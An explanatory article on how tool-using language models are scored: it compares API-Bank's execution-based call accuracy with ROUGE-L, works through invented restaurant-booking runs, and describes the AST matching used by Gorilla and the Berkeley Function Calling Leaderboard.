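# Evaluating tool-augmented language models: why live API execution, ROUGE and accuracy give different verdicts

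## What is a tool-using language model, and what can be scored?

A language model takes in text and produces text. A tool-using (or tool-augmented) language model can also write requests to outside programs and use what they return in its answer. Most of these programs are APIs (application programming interfaces), through which one piece of software requests data or an action from another. This lets a model report today's weather, which isn't in its training data, or cancel an order. Researchers test this ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Some rules compare the model's request with a stored correct one, others compare its final wording with a stored answer, and others score what happens when the request is run. The same models can rank differently depending on the rule.

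*What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng et al., 2024) defines a tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the function call and its arguments. It distinguishes perception tools, which fetch information (the current time), computation tools, which work out a result (a calculator), and action tools, which change something (a post on a website). One tool can do several of these jobs; a database query may read, calculate or write. Action tools can also be scored on what they change, since a booking, for example, should leave a record. A weather lookup changes nothing, so any mistake is in the request or the answer.

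Tool-using language models are older than the benchmarks that test them. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces their development through systems such as WebGPT, which browsed the web for evidence, and LaMDA, a dialogue model with a calculator and a translator. Around 2023, researchers began training models on large collections of APIs. They then tested the models, first on single requests and later on whole tasks in simulated shops, offices and websites.

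### From request to reply

Suppose a restaurant app passes a model the request "Book a table for two at Roma for 7 pm tonight" and offers it one tool, `book_table`.

The app sends the model a description of the tool along with the user's words. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, a description consists mainly of a name, an explanation of when and how to use the function, and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments and their types. OpenAI's system inserts the descriptions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, so the model reads them as text and they take up room. OpenAI suggests fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and offers a search tool that loads others on demand. A benchmark with thousands of APIs needs a similar search before the model chooses a tool, and a task may fail because of that search.

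The model then writes a tool call, which is the name of a tool plus values for its arguments:

`book_table(restaurant="Roma", party_size=2, time="19:00")`

In this call, the model has changed "for two" to the number 2 and "7 pm" to a 24-hour time. It has left out "tonight" because this `book_table` takes no date and always books for the same evening. No table has been booked yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, "The model never runs anything on its own." The app's code reads the tool's name and arguments from the model's output, contacts the booking service, and sends the service's response back to the model as a further message. (Anthropic's servers run a few tools themselves, including web search.) The model receives the tool's description and result, but not the code that runs it. It then writes either another call or a reply to the user, and the process repeats as often as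 the task requires.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for the same exchange when the tools sit on separate servers. A client program requests a server's list of tools and then calls them by name. How MCP reports failures matters for scoring. A malformed request produces a protocol error, which a model is unlikely to be able to fix. A service outage or a date in the wrong format comes back as an ordinary tool result with an error flag, so the model can read it and try again.

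Retrying a tool call helps only when the model caused the error. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, if a call lacks a required argument, Claude models retry two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user. In the same document's example of a weather service that is down, Claude tells the user that the service is unavailable and suggests trying later, which is about the best any model could do.

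The model's own mistakes fall into a few types. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *On the Tool Manipulation Capability of Open-source Large Language Models*, illustrate them with a robot that should move to position (20, 30). A model may pick the wrong function and raise the arm, or pick the right function and swap the coordinates. It may also wrap the correct call in explanatory prose, so that the output will not run as code. On one hundred weather queries, GPT-4 failed 19% of the time, with 14 points from wrong arguments, 5 from output that would not run, and none from a wrong function. CodeGen, an open model, failed 93% of the time, with 63 points from wrong arguments and 30 from a wrong function. Both models are now outdated. Each failure was also counted under only one type, and as a wrong argument only if it fit neither of the others, so if anything the figures understate how often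 the arguments were wrong.

### Four things to score

When the loop ends, a benchmark can score the individual calls, their order, any changes to the outside system, or the text the user reads.

Scoring the call is the most direct method. The benchmark's creators record a call they consider correct for each request, and the model's call is compared with this reference. *API-Bank* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) does this and separately scores the reply by its overlap with a reference text. Checking calls can show why a model failed if someone looks beyond the total score. Hu and colleagues point out that a pass or fail result alone often hides whether the model misread the request, broke the format or chose the wrong tool. They also list benchmarks in which the model should sometimes make no call, and instead answer directly or ask the user a question first.

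A trajectory is a whole attempt, including its calls, results and messages. Scoring the sequence of calls means checking whether the right ones came in a sensible order. *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) does this because a final answer alone does not show where tool use went wrong. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* (2026) finds the longest series of calls that the model's sequence and the reference share, in order but with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the longer sequence. If the reference is "find train, check seat, buy ticket" and the model skips the seat check, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. If the model checks the same seat twice, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. The same paper also uses F1, which balances missing calls against unnecessary ones, to compare the two sets of calls regardless of order. The skipped check then scores 0.8 and the repeated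 check scores 1, since a set ignores duplicates. Neither score measures whether the ticket was actually bought.

To tell whether a tool-using model completed its task, one has to look at the outside system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of an attempt, which may end with "Your flight has been booked", from its outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes the usual check, final-state evaluation, which runs the reference calls, records the resulting state, and passes any attempt that ends in an equivalent state. *StateForge* (2026) defines success in terms of change. Each task has an initial state *S*₀ and a target change Δ, which the model never sees, and an attempt succeeds if the final state shows the changes in Δ and everything unrelated is left alone. Several different sequences of calls can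 therefore be correct.

Checking the effect with a single yes or no at the end ignores wasted steps and the quality of the conversation, as *A Matter of TASTE* concedes. If the target is wrong, the score can be wrong too. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The model served the customer better than the benchmark's designers had planned, but the attempt was marked as a failure.

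An experiment by Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AGIBenchmark*, shows how much the effect of a call can differ from the call itself. They gave fifteen open-weight models twelve tasks that required a change in a simulated system, such as a booking or a refund, and made the first attempt at that change return an ambiguous status. The change had gone through in half of the episodes but not in the other half. The models completed 67 of 180 tasks when it had gone through and 14 of 180 when it had not, compared with 70 of 180 with normal replies. A scorer that looked only at the first call could not have told the two situations apart. In 235 of the 310 episodes where the ambiguity arose, the models neither successfully looked up the true state nor successfully retried. Each task ran only once per condition and the paper calls this breakdown exploratory, so the exact ratio deserves little weight,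 but a gap of 67 to 14 is hard to attribute to noise.

The last thing to score is the final text. When a user asks about the weather, the text is all they receive, so a correct lookup followed by a wrong temperature is worthless to them. *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* therefore compares the words of the answer with a reference and separately checks its numbers to within 0.01. When the user asks for an action, the text is weaker evidence of success. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a booking summary for a ticket that was never issued. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which uses a language model as judge, instructs the judge to trust tool results and database changes and to treat a message such as "Done!" as an unverified claim. The text should still be checked even when the state is right, because a user who reads a false report will act on it.

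A benchmark can score more than one of the four. Anthropic sketches a test for a customer who wants a refund. It requires a processed refund in the database, calls that include an identity check and a refund of at most $100, no more than ten turns, and a reply that a judging model finds clear and sympathetic. Published leaderboards, however, tend to report one headline figure, so it matters a great deal which of the four that figure measures.

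### One request, four runs

For the Roma request, the reference call is `book_table(restaurant="Roma", party_size=2, time="19:00")`, as above, and the reference answer is "Your table for two at Roma is booked for 7 pm". In runs A, B and C, the app offers `book_table` and two other tools, one that lists free slots and one that reserves a slot by its number. In run D, it offers only `book_table`.

| Run | Calls | Roma's bookings afterwards | Reply to the user |
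|---|---|---|---|
| A | `book_table(restaurant="Roma", party_size=2, time="19:00")` | Two people, 7 pm | "Done, Roma expects you both at seven" |
| B | `book_table(restaurant="Roma", party_size=2, time="20:00")` | Two people, 8 pm | "Your table for two at Roma is booked for 8 pm" |
| C | `find_slots(restaurant="Roma", party_size=2)`, then `reserve_slot(slot_id=14)`, where slot 14 is the 7 pm table | Two people, 7 pm | "Your table for two at Roma is booked for 7 pm" |
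| D | `book_table(restaurant="Roma", party_size=2, time="19:00")`, which returns an error | None | "Sorry, the booking service is not responding" |

Run A differs from the reference only in the wording of its reply. Run B makes the booking an hour off and gives the same wrong time in its reply. Run C reaches the same booking as the reference by a route that the reference does not contain. In run D, the model makes exactly the reference call, but the service is down. All four replies accurately report what happened, so none is comparable to the summary of a ticket that never existed. A model that gave the reference answer in run D would make that kind of error by reporting a booking that was never made.

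### Two benchmarks called ToolBench

Two unrelated benchmarks from 2023 are both called ToolBench. Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced one in *ToolLLM*, building it from 16,464 web APIs on the RapidAPI marketplace. Its test requests have no fixed reference path, and a language model judges the attempts. The other, by Xu and colleagues, covers eight software tools, from Google Sheets to robot control. Li and colleagues list them as ToolBench1 and ToolBench2, but most papers write only "ToolBench", so readers have to check the citation to see which one is meant. From here on, "ToolBench" means the benchmark of Qin and colleagues unless Xu is named.

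## How do API-Bank's accuracy and ROUGE-L work, and why do they rank models differently?

API-Bank, the 2023 benchmark by Li and colleagues, scores a model's tool calls and its replies to the user separately. Accuracy is the share of calls that count as correct. ROUGE-L measures how closely the wording of a reply follows a stored reply. The two metrics can rank models differently. In the published results, GPT-4 made many more correct calls than GPT-3.5-turbo but had a lower ROUGE-L score.

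### What API-Bank contains

The final version of API-Bank, which Li and colleagues presented at EMNLP in December 2023, has 73 runnable APIs and 314 annotated dialogues between a user and an assistant, containing 753 API calls. An earlier version had 53 APIs, 264 dialogues and 568 calls, so a paper that gives those numbers is describing the older set. Of the 73 APIs, 22 look up or process information (a search engine, a translator, a calculator) and 19 manage a schedule (alarms, reminders, meetings). The rest mostly deal with health records, user accounts, smart homes and bank accounts.

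The dialogues test three abilities. For *Call*, the prompt describes the APIs that the dialogue needs, and the model has to write the right call at the right moment. For *Retrieve+Call*, the prompt describes only `ToolSearcher`, an API that takes keywords and returns the description of the best-matching tool, so the model has to find a tool before using it. *Plan+Retrieve+Call* starts from a one-sentence request, such as calculating a financial analyst's monthly salary after taxes. The model must work out that it needs one tool for the salary and another for the tax, search for each, and pass the salary it finds to the tax calculator.

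Many of the APIs also require a login. To add a reminder or delete a meeting, the model must ask the user for a username and password, exchange them for a token with `GetUserToken`, and include the token in the next call. In the first version's results, from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo often skipped the login or made up the name of an API instead of searching for one. `GetUserToken` accounted for 33 of its 181 failed calls at the easiest level, and `ToolSearcher` for 34 of its 80 failures at the next level.

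The first version of the API-Bank paper scored planning differently. People played the user in eight scenarios, and Li and colleagues counted how many conversation turns the model took to complete every reference call. GPT-3.5-turbo took 79 turns in total and GPT-4 took 58, while people doing the model's job took 43. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the testers' own behaviour affected these counts. The final version scores planning by the model's API calls instead.

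### How a call earns a point

Accuracy is the number of correct calls divided by the number of calls tested. API-Bank decides whether a call is correct by running it and checking what comes back, so the call doesn't have to match the reference call letter for letter. At the easiest level of the first version, GPT-3.5-turbo got 218 of 399 calls right, or 54.64%.

CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.benchmarks.apibank*, which adapts the original evaluation program for an open-source agent framework, shows the steps. For each call in a dialogue, the program gives the model the conversation up to that point and prompts it for the next call in square brackets. The model gets no point if its output contains no bracketed call or if the API name differs from the one in the reference call. If the names match, the program runs the model's call, and a check written for that API compares the result with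 the recorded result of the reference call.

Li and colleagues count a call as correct if it makes the same database query or change as the reference and returns the same result. A `ToolSearcher` call can therefore use any keywords that find the same tool as the reference, while an `AddAlarm` call must give exactly the same time. Comparing the calls as strings would reject every search that used different keywords.

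None of this needs an outside service. The databases are local, and in the first version each began with ten entries. A component called `ToolManager` restores them before every dialogue and keeps any changes until the dialogue ends, so a model that adds a reminder and then looks it up will find it. The search engine's results are hard-coded. The same call therefore returns the same answer on every run, which a live search engine could not guarantee. (Later benchmarks have built much larger substitutes for real services.)

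The recorded results come from the same system. For the first version, ChatGPT drafted the dialogues from descriptions of the APIs, and people checked them and discarded about half. ChatGPT could only guess what an API would return, so Li and colleagues ran each call and stored the real output as the reference.

Suppose the Roma request were part of API-Bank. Run A makes the reference call and earns the point. Run B's call has 20:00 as the time, so it doesn't. Run C ends with the right booking but also gets no point, because its first call is to `find_slots` and the reference call is to `book_table`. Under the paper's error categories, this would be an "API hallucination", which the appendix defines as any mismatch between the predicted and reference names, even if the predicted tool exists. Run D makes the reference call and would also earn the point, because a local database doesn't go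 down. API-Bank's accuracy avoids many of the problems of string matching, but it still accepts only one named tool at each step.

API-Bank also tests each call separately, using a conversation history in which all the earlier calls are correct, so the model never has to notice or repair its own earlier mistakes. A mistake can still carry over in one way, because the program runs the model's calls on a database that lasts for the whole dialogue. If the model fails to add a reminder, a correct query for that reminder later may come back empty and count as wrong.

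A model can also lose points for behaviour that a user might welcome. Of GPT-3.5-turbo's 181 failures at the easiest level of the first version, 127 contained no call. Sometimes the model asked the user to confirm first, or announced that it was about to make a call. Li and colleagues accept that some of these replies would be reasonable in an ordinary conversation, but counted them as wrong because the prompt had clearly asked for a call. This scoring is fair as a test of following the prompt, but it makes accuracy a poor estimate of how often GPT-3.5-turbo would have helped someone.

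LeVine, Evers and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricRefine* that a method can improve results on whole tasks without improving this kind of score. In their method, a language model writes a checklist for the task, marks its own draft against it and revises the draft before any code runs. On M3ToolEval, where each task chains several tools and the final value has to be right, this raised the average success rate of seven models from 0.62 to 0.86. With the same method, the accuracy of four OpenAI models on API-Bank fell from about 0.72 to about 0.69.

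The drop amounts to one or two calls in a trial of about 50, which could be noise, but the errors behind it are more informative. LeVine and colleagues examined 62 calls that the model had got right without the checklist and wrong with it. In 69% of them, the checklist had led the model to choose a different API. In 17 of the 62, the reference call cancelled a registration and the revised call modified it. The checklist drew on the whole dialogue, including earlier modifications, without information about which step came next. A model therefore does well on API-Bank by finding the next call in a conversation that someone else has written, but completing a task from start to finish takes other skills as well.

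### ROUGE-L, worked by hand

Chin-Yew Lin designed ROUGE, a family of scores, to judge automatic summaries by the words they share with human-written ones. The L stands for longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. The train-ticket example matched calls in the same way.

Suppose the reference has *m* words, the model's reply has *n* words, and the longest common subsequence has LCS words. Precision is the share of the reply that matches, LCS / *n*. Recall is the share of the reference that the reply covers, LCS / *m*. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to

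F1 = 2 × LCS / (*m* + *n*)

A reply identical to the reference scores 1, and a reply that shares no words with it scores 0. The program that CAMEL-AI adapted averages these ROUGE-L F1 scores over all the replies.

The reference answer for the Roma request, "Your table for two at Roma is booked for 7 pm", has 11 words. Run A's reply, "Done, Roma expects you both at seven", has 7. They share only "at" and "Roma", which appear in opposite orders, so the LCS is 1. Precision is 1/7, recall is 1/11, and F1 is 2/18, or 0.11. Run D's reply, "Sorry, the booking service is not responding", also has 7 words and shares only "is" with the reference, so its F1 is also 0.11. Run B's reply differs from the reference only in the hour.

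| Run | Words in reply | LCS | ROUGE-L | Call correct by API-Bank's rule? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 1 | 0.11 | Yes | Right booking |
| B | 11 | 10 | 0.91 | No | Booking an hour late |
| C | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | No | Right booking |
| D | 7 | 1 | 0.11 | Yes | No booking |

ROUGE-L scores the booking at the wrong time much higher than the correct booking in run A, which ties with a run that booked nothing. Runs A and C left the restaurant with the same reservation, but their scores are at opposite ends of the table. The two runs with correct calls have the two lowest ROUGE-L scores, so accuracy and ROUGE-L split the four runs in exactly opposite ways. Because the runs are invented, they can't show how often this happens, only that nothing in the formula prevents it.

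Small changes to the reply make the problem easier to see:

- "Your table for two at Roma is booked for 19:00" is correct, but it shares only 9 words with the reference and scores 18/21, or 0.86. That is less than run B got for the wrong hour.
- "Your table for two at Roma is not booked for 7 pm" means the opposite of the reference. It contains all 11 reference words plus one more, and scores 22/23, or 0.96.
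- If the model gives the reference answer word for word and then adds "Would you like me to send you a reminder an hour before?", the reply is 12 words longer and the score drops from 1.00 to 0.65.

ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, even though the hour and the word "not" matter far more than "your" or "is" in a reply about a booking.

### The results of 2023

Li and colleagues tested some of the best-known models of 2023 and several small open ones. All are now outdated, so the figures below are useful only to show how the two scores can conflict.

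| Dialogues | Model | Accuracy | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three abilities | GPT-4 | 60.24% | 0.391 |
| All three abilities | GPT-3.5-turbo | 47.16% | 0.427 |
| Call only | GPT-4 | 63.66% | 0.369 |
| Call only | Lynx-7B | 49.87% | 0.433 |

GPT-4 leads GPT-3.5-turbo by 13 points in call accuracy, but its replies have a lower ROUGE-L. On Call alone, its ROUGE-L is also lower than that of Lynx-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on a separate set of API-Bank dialogues. Of two weaker models, Alpaca-7B made more correct calls, but GPT-3 Davinci had the higher ROUGE-L.

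The first version of the paper reported accuracy and ROUGE-L for only two models, and GPT-3.5-turbo beat Davinci on both. At the easiest level, Davinci got 2 of 399 calls right (0.50%) and its replies scored 0.10 on ROUGE-L, against 54.64% and 0.46 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Almost any metric will correctly rank two models when one is much better at everything. The two metrics disagreed once the comparison included models that were closer in ability or had different writing styles.

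The gaps in ROUGE-L are also smaller than they look. Suppose a model's reply shares 9 words, in order, with a 20-word reference reply. It scores 18/42, or 0.43, if it is 22 words long, and 18/46, or 0.39, if it is 26 words long. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 scored roughly 0.43 and 0.39 overall, so four extra words per reply would be enough to put GPT-4 behind. This only illustrates the scale, since real replies vary in length and the published figures are averages. By comparison, GPT-4's 13-point lead in accuracy means it made about 13 more correct calls in every hundred.

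### Why the two scores part

API-Bank tests calls and replies with separate prompts, and the prompt for replies already contains the correct call. In the paper, the template for the reply test has a line for the API request after the conversation. The code creates two test items for each call in a dialogue. The first stops just before the call and expects the model to write it. The second always includes the reference call and its recorded result, whatever the model wrote for the first, and expects the reply that comes next.

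A model's ROUGE-L score therefore doesn't depend on whether it can make calls, which explains how Davinci could score above zero on replies with almost no correct calls. Li and colleagues concluded that Davinci could read a call and its result but could not write a call. For the same reason, a high ROUGE-L score is no evidence that a model would tell the user the truth in practice, where it would have to work from the result of its own call.

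The worked example above is a little unfair to API-Bank for the same reason. In API-Bank's reply test, the model would see a successful booking for 7 pm before writing its reply, so it could write "booked for 8 pm" only by misreading that result. Run D's situation would not arise either. Runs A and C would still score 0.11 and 1.00, although they tell the user the same thing.

That gap arises because ROUGE-L compares the model's reply with only one reference for each test item, the assistant's reply in the annotated dialogue. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues acknowledged that a correct reply may take other forms. They used similarity for the time being and wrote, "We are still exploring more reasonable methods of evaluation."

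The stored reply may not be a good one, either. In the paper's example for Plan+Retrieve+Call, the user asks for a financial analyst's monthly salary after taxes. The tools return 100,000 for the salary and 70,000 after tax, and the assistant tells the user that the monthly salary after taxes is $70,000. Both figures are almost certainly annual. A model that divided by twelve would get a lower ROUGE-L score, though only by a word or so, because the most important number in the reply has little effect on the score.

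Style also affects ROUGE-L. A model that likes to add an explanation, a polite question or an offer of further help makes *n* larger without adding to the LCS, and loses points on every reply. A model trained on similar dialogues has an advantage because it has seen how such replies are usually worded. Lynx-7B was trained on 1,888 dialogues made for API-Bank, while GPT-4 had only the prompt. This is probably part of why Lynx-7B scored higher on replies, but someone would have to read the replies to find out how much of the gap comes from style and how much from GPT-4's replies being worse, because averages alone can't show that.

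Accuracy also depends on the format of a call, which can change how models rank. Some of GPT-4's failures were calls that the program could not parse, so the model lost points for format whether or not it had picked the right tool. But a call in the wrong format would fail in a real application too, while a reply in a different style would work just as well.

### What can be said for ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L takes almost no compute and gives the same reply the same score every time. It doesn't need a working API, human graders or a second language model, so researchers can rescore old replies years later, even after every service involved has shut down.

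ROUGE-L also evaluates the model's replies, which accuracy ignores. A model that made every call correctly but misread every result and told every user the wrong thing would still have 100% accuracy on API-Bank. Li and colleagues included the reply test to find out whether a model understands what an API returns, and dropping ROUGE-L without replacing it would leave that ability untested.

ROUGE-L can also help identify a model that has broken down. An empty reply scores 0, and the code that CAMEL-AI adapted logs every reply that scores below 0.2. This is a sensible use of a crude measure as long as someone reads the log, because it would include run A's friendly and accurate "Done, Roma expects you both at seven" as well as run D's apology.

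Even for a sum with a single right answer, ROUGE-L can score a wrong reply that copies the reference's format above a correct reply that is phrased differently. API-Bank's prompts include a calculator example whose answer is "The result of (5+3)*6 is 48", which is 6 words if the formula counts as one. Suppose one model replies "The result is 48" and another replies "The result of (5+3)*6 is 46". The correct reply scores 8/10, or 0.80, and the wrong one scores 10/12, or 0.83.

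ROUGE-L can still be useful for comparing two versions of the same model, where style changes little, and a sudden fall in the score would be worth investigating. It is much weaker for comparing models from different developers with different writing habits, which is how API-Bank used it.

### The precedent from code

Researchers who test code-writing models had run into the same problem two years earlier. They had often used BLEU, a metric from machine translation that counts the short runs of words a text shares with a reference. But one wrong symbol can break a program that closely resembles the reference, and a program that looks nothing like the reference can still work.

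*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, tested this on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python problems, each with hidden tests that a program must pass. Wrong programs often had higher BLEU scores than correct ones. For four randomly chosen problems, the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect solutions overlapped so much that no cut-off would have separated them cleanly. The researchers scored Codex by running its programs instead. HumanEval became a standard benchmark, usually scored by running the code.

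*ICE-Score* (2023) compared several scores with the results of running the code, problem by problem, in several programming languages. Averaged over the languages, BLEU had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.27 with whether a program worked, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, so a higher BLEU score makes working code a little more likely. ICE-Score's own method, which asks a language model to grade the code, reached 0.34, still far too low to replace running the program. *SENAI* (2025) also warns that BLEU and ROUGE may miss whether code runs and does its job.

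The lesson applies almost unchanged to tool calls, because a call is a very short program and API-Bank runs it. It applies less well to replies, which can't be run. The Codex researchers faced the same problem when they trained a model to describe code in words. They had no automatic test for the descriptions, so they graded 1,640 of them by hand instead of using BLEU, and counted a description as correct only if it specified the code accurately. Careful hand grading of API-Bank's replies could have settled whether GPT-4 really explained results less well than GPT-3.5-turbo, but it would have taken a lot of time.

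### What papers report now

Several recent papers that use API-Bank report only its accuracy. LeVine and colleagues state that they didn't use the ROUGE-L function, which is still in the evaluation program. *Beyond Single-Shot* (2026), a study of how models search for tools, reports average accuracy on the first two levels. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports accuracy on all three. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) lists the assistant's final reply as part of each API-Bank item, but tests whether the model can write the API call.

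"API-Bank accuracy" may not mean the same thing in every paper. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring as an exact match of API names and parameters. That is stricter than the original rule, which lets a search succeed with any keywords that find the right tool. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* describes Level 2 as several calls with simple dependencies, whereas in the original, Level 2 is distinct because the model has to search for its tools. LeVine and colleagues tested about 50 calls per trial, while the full benchmark has 753. Two papers may therefore report different accuracies for the same model without either being wrong.

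Some benchmarks that don't use ROUGE-L leave models' replies unscored. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) tests models on financial questions and scores only which tools they call, on the grounds that open-ended questions about finance have no standard answer. This avoids rewarding one wording over another, but a model that calls all the right tools and then gives bad advice would get full marks.

*SAGE* (2026) uses a language model instead of ROUGE-L to judge replies. The judge compares each reply with an expected answer written by a person and scores it from 1 to 5. It doesn't look at the calls, which SAGE evaluates separately, as API-Bank does, by counting how often the tested model used all the expected tools and how often it used any others. A competent judge should recognize that "expects you both at seven" and "booked for 7 pm" mean the same thing, though judges also make errors.

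Some newer work still uses word overlap, usually with something added. The word comparison in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents* ignores order and gives the Roma runs 0.24 for A, 0.90 for B, 1.00 for C and 0.12 for D. Run A now scores higher than run D, because "at" and "Roma" both count, but run B still scores far higher than run A. The paper's separate number check catches run B, which has an 8 instead of a 7, but it also fails run A for writing "seven" as a word. Checking the important values separately clearly improves on ROUGE-L alone, provided the program can recognise a value in whatever form the model writes it.

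*UniToolCall* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts seven public benchmarks to a common format and applies ROUGE-L to the model's calls instead of its replies. It standardises the call and the reference, then checks for an exact match. If there is none, it accepts the call when the tool's name is right and the ROUGE-L score between the two is at least 0.7. This allows harmless differences in wording, such as a search query phrased slightly differently.

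The 0.7 threshold may also let harmful mismatches through. Suppose the score covers all of a call's arguments together and each argument counts as one word. A call with one wrong value out of three then scores 0.67 and fails, while one with one wrong value out of four scores 0.75 and passes. Run B's booking for 20:00 would fail, but the same mistake would pass if `book_table` also took the customer's name. Liang and colleagues report both the flexible score and a strict one that requires every value to match, and the difference between them shows how many calls depend on the threshold.

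## How can a tool call be scored without running it?

API-Bank can run a model's calls because Li and colleagues built a small local database behind its APIs. Many benchmarks have only descriptions of their tools, so they compare the model's call with a reference call. Some require identical text, and others accept any call that names the right tool. Every such rule rejects some calls that would have done the job (false rejections) and accepts some that would not have worked (false acceptances). Loosening a rule usually reduces false rejections but adds false acceptances.

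### Whole strings, tool names and argument F1

Exact string match requires the model's call to match the reference character for character. For the Roma request, `book_table(party_size=2, restaurant="Roma", time="19:00")` would fail because the reference puts the restaurant first, even though the order of named arguments doesn't change what the call does in Python. Single quotation marks around "Roma" would also cause a failure. A model's score therefore depends partly on whether it formats calls in the same style as the reference.

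Tool-name match checks only whether the model called the right function. It is useful when finding the tool is the hard part, as in a benchmark with thousands of APIs. But in the weather test by Xu and colleagues, 14 of GPT-4's 19 failed calls had the right function and wrong arguments, so tool-name match would have counted them as correct.

A score labelled "strict" can still ignore a tool call's arguments. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model that beat commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with a "Strict Precision" of 93.0% on single-turn requests. An attempt scores 1 if it has the right number of calls and every tool name matches, whatever the arguments are, and 0 otherwise. A separate score, "Strict Parameter Accuracy", is the share of calls in which the name and every value are right. If a request needs two calls and the model names both tools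 correctly but gets one value wrong in one call, its Strict Precision is 1 and its Strict Parameter Accuracy is 0.5.

Argument F1 gives partial credit. It treats each argument and its value as one item, such as `party_size=2`, and counts how many items the call and the reference share. The formula is the same as for ROUGE-L, with items in place of words:

F1 = 2 × matching items / (items in the call + items in the reference)

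The Roma reference has three items.

| Model's call | Items | Matching | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Time is 20:00 (run B) | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Leaves out the time | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Adds `note="window seat"` | 4 | 3 | 0.86 |

The call without a time scores higher than run B's, although `book_table` couldn't make a booking from it. Run B's call executes but books the wrong hour. Partial credit shows how close a model came, which helps developers during training, but the average is hard to interpret. A model that gets one argument in three wrong on every call has an F1 of 0.67 and never makes a correct booking. Another model with the same F1 might get two calls in three exactly right and every argument wrong in the third.

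Argument F1 also depends on how the scorer handles a wrong tool. If a call to the wrong tool scores 0, run C scores 0. Run C's two calls contain the restaurant, the party size and a slot number, and two of these three arguments match. If the scorer pools all the arguments and ignores the tool names, run C scores 0.67, the same as run B. Argument F1 scores are hard to compare across papers unless they specify this rule.

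### AST matching in Gorilla

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the structure a parser builds from code. For a tool call, the function is the root and its arguments are the branches. The tree leaves out spaces and quotation marks, and a program can compare the arguments one by one.

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Gorilla*, used AST matching to score a model they had trained to write API calls. Their benchmark, APIBench, has 1,645 API calls, each of which loads a machine-learning model from one of three public collections: TorchHub, TensorFlow Hub or HuggingFace. Suppose a user wants to classify images and the model writes `torch.hub.load("pytorch/vision", "densenet121", pretrained=True)`. The scoring works like this:

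1. The program parses the output and finds the part of the tree whose root is the relevant function, `torch.hub.load`.
2. It looks up which arguments to check. For this function they are the repository and the model name. It skips `pretrained`, which is optional.
3. It searches the dataset for an entry with the same function and the same two values.
4. A matching entry identifies the API that the model called, and the researchers use the dataset to decide whether that API does the same job as the reference. If there is no matching entry, the call counts as a hallucination, meaning an invented tool. A real API that is wrong for the request counts as an ordinary error.

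Patil and colleagues considered running the code against test cases, as HumanEval does, but a request for a tool call has too many right answers. More than 40 models in the dataset's domain can classify an image, and the Densenet family alone comes in four configurations. A test case can't easily establish that the one the language model chose is equivalent to the reference.

Counting hallucinations separately from other errors helps to explain a score. In 2023, with no documentation in the prompt, GPT-3.5 got 48.4% of the TorchHub requests right and GPT-4 got 38.7%. GPT-3.5 made more ordinary errors (32.8% against 24.7%) but invented an API about half as often (18.8% against 36.6%).

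A valid call can look invented if the dataset doesn't include it. HuggingFace hosted about 200,000 models at the time, and APIBench includes 925 of them. Patil and colleagues therefore checked only whether the other models named the right domain, such as image classification. Their own model, Gorilla, had to pass the full check. Gorilla scored 71.7% on HuggingFace and GPT-4 scored 19.8%. Gorilla led despite the stricter check, but the size of the gap means little because the two models were scored differently.

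Skipping optional arguments means that some wrong calls are accepted. The example call would still match with `pretrained=False`, even though it would load the same network untrained, which is useless for classifying images.

### How the Berkeley leaderboard applies it

The Gorilla group at Berkeley launched the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) in February 2024. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) say AST evaluation scales easily to thousands of functions because nobody has to build or host them. BFCL gives the model descriptions of the available functions, which APIBench's zero-shot test does not.

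For each request, BFCL's reference contains the function name and a list of acceptable values for every argument. For the Roma request, the list for `time` might contain "19:00" and "7 pm". The checker then works through these steps:

1. Parse the model's output into calls. Output that doesn't parse fails.
2. Check that the function name is the same as in the reference.
3. Check that every required argument is present and that the call has no arguments missing from the function's description. The model may leave out an optional argument if the reference allows it.
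4. Check the type of each value. The number 2 passes for `party_size`, but the text "2" doesn't.
5. Check that each value is on its list of acceptable values. For text, the checker ignores capital letters, spaces and some punctuation.
6. If the request needs several calls, pair them with the reference calls in any order. Each must find a match, and one missing or surplus call fails the whole answer.

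The order doesn't matter in the last step because these calls are independent. If a user wants tables at both Roma and Napoli, the app can book either one first.

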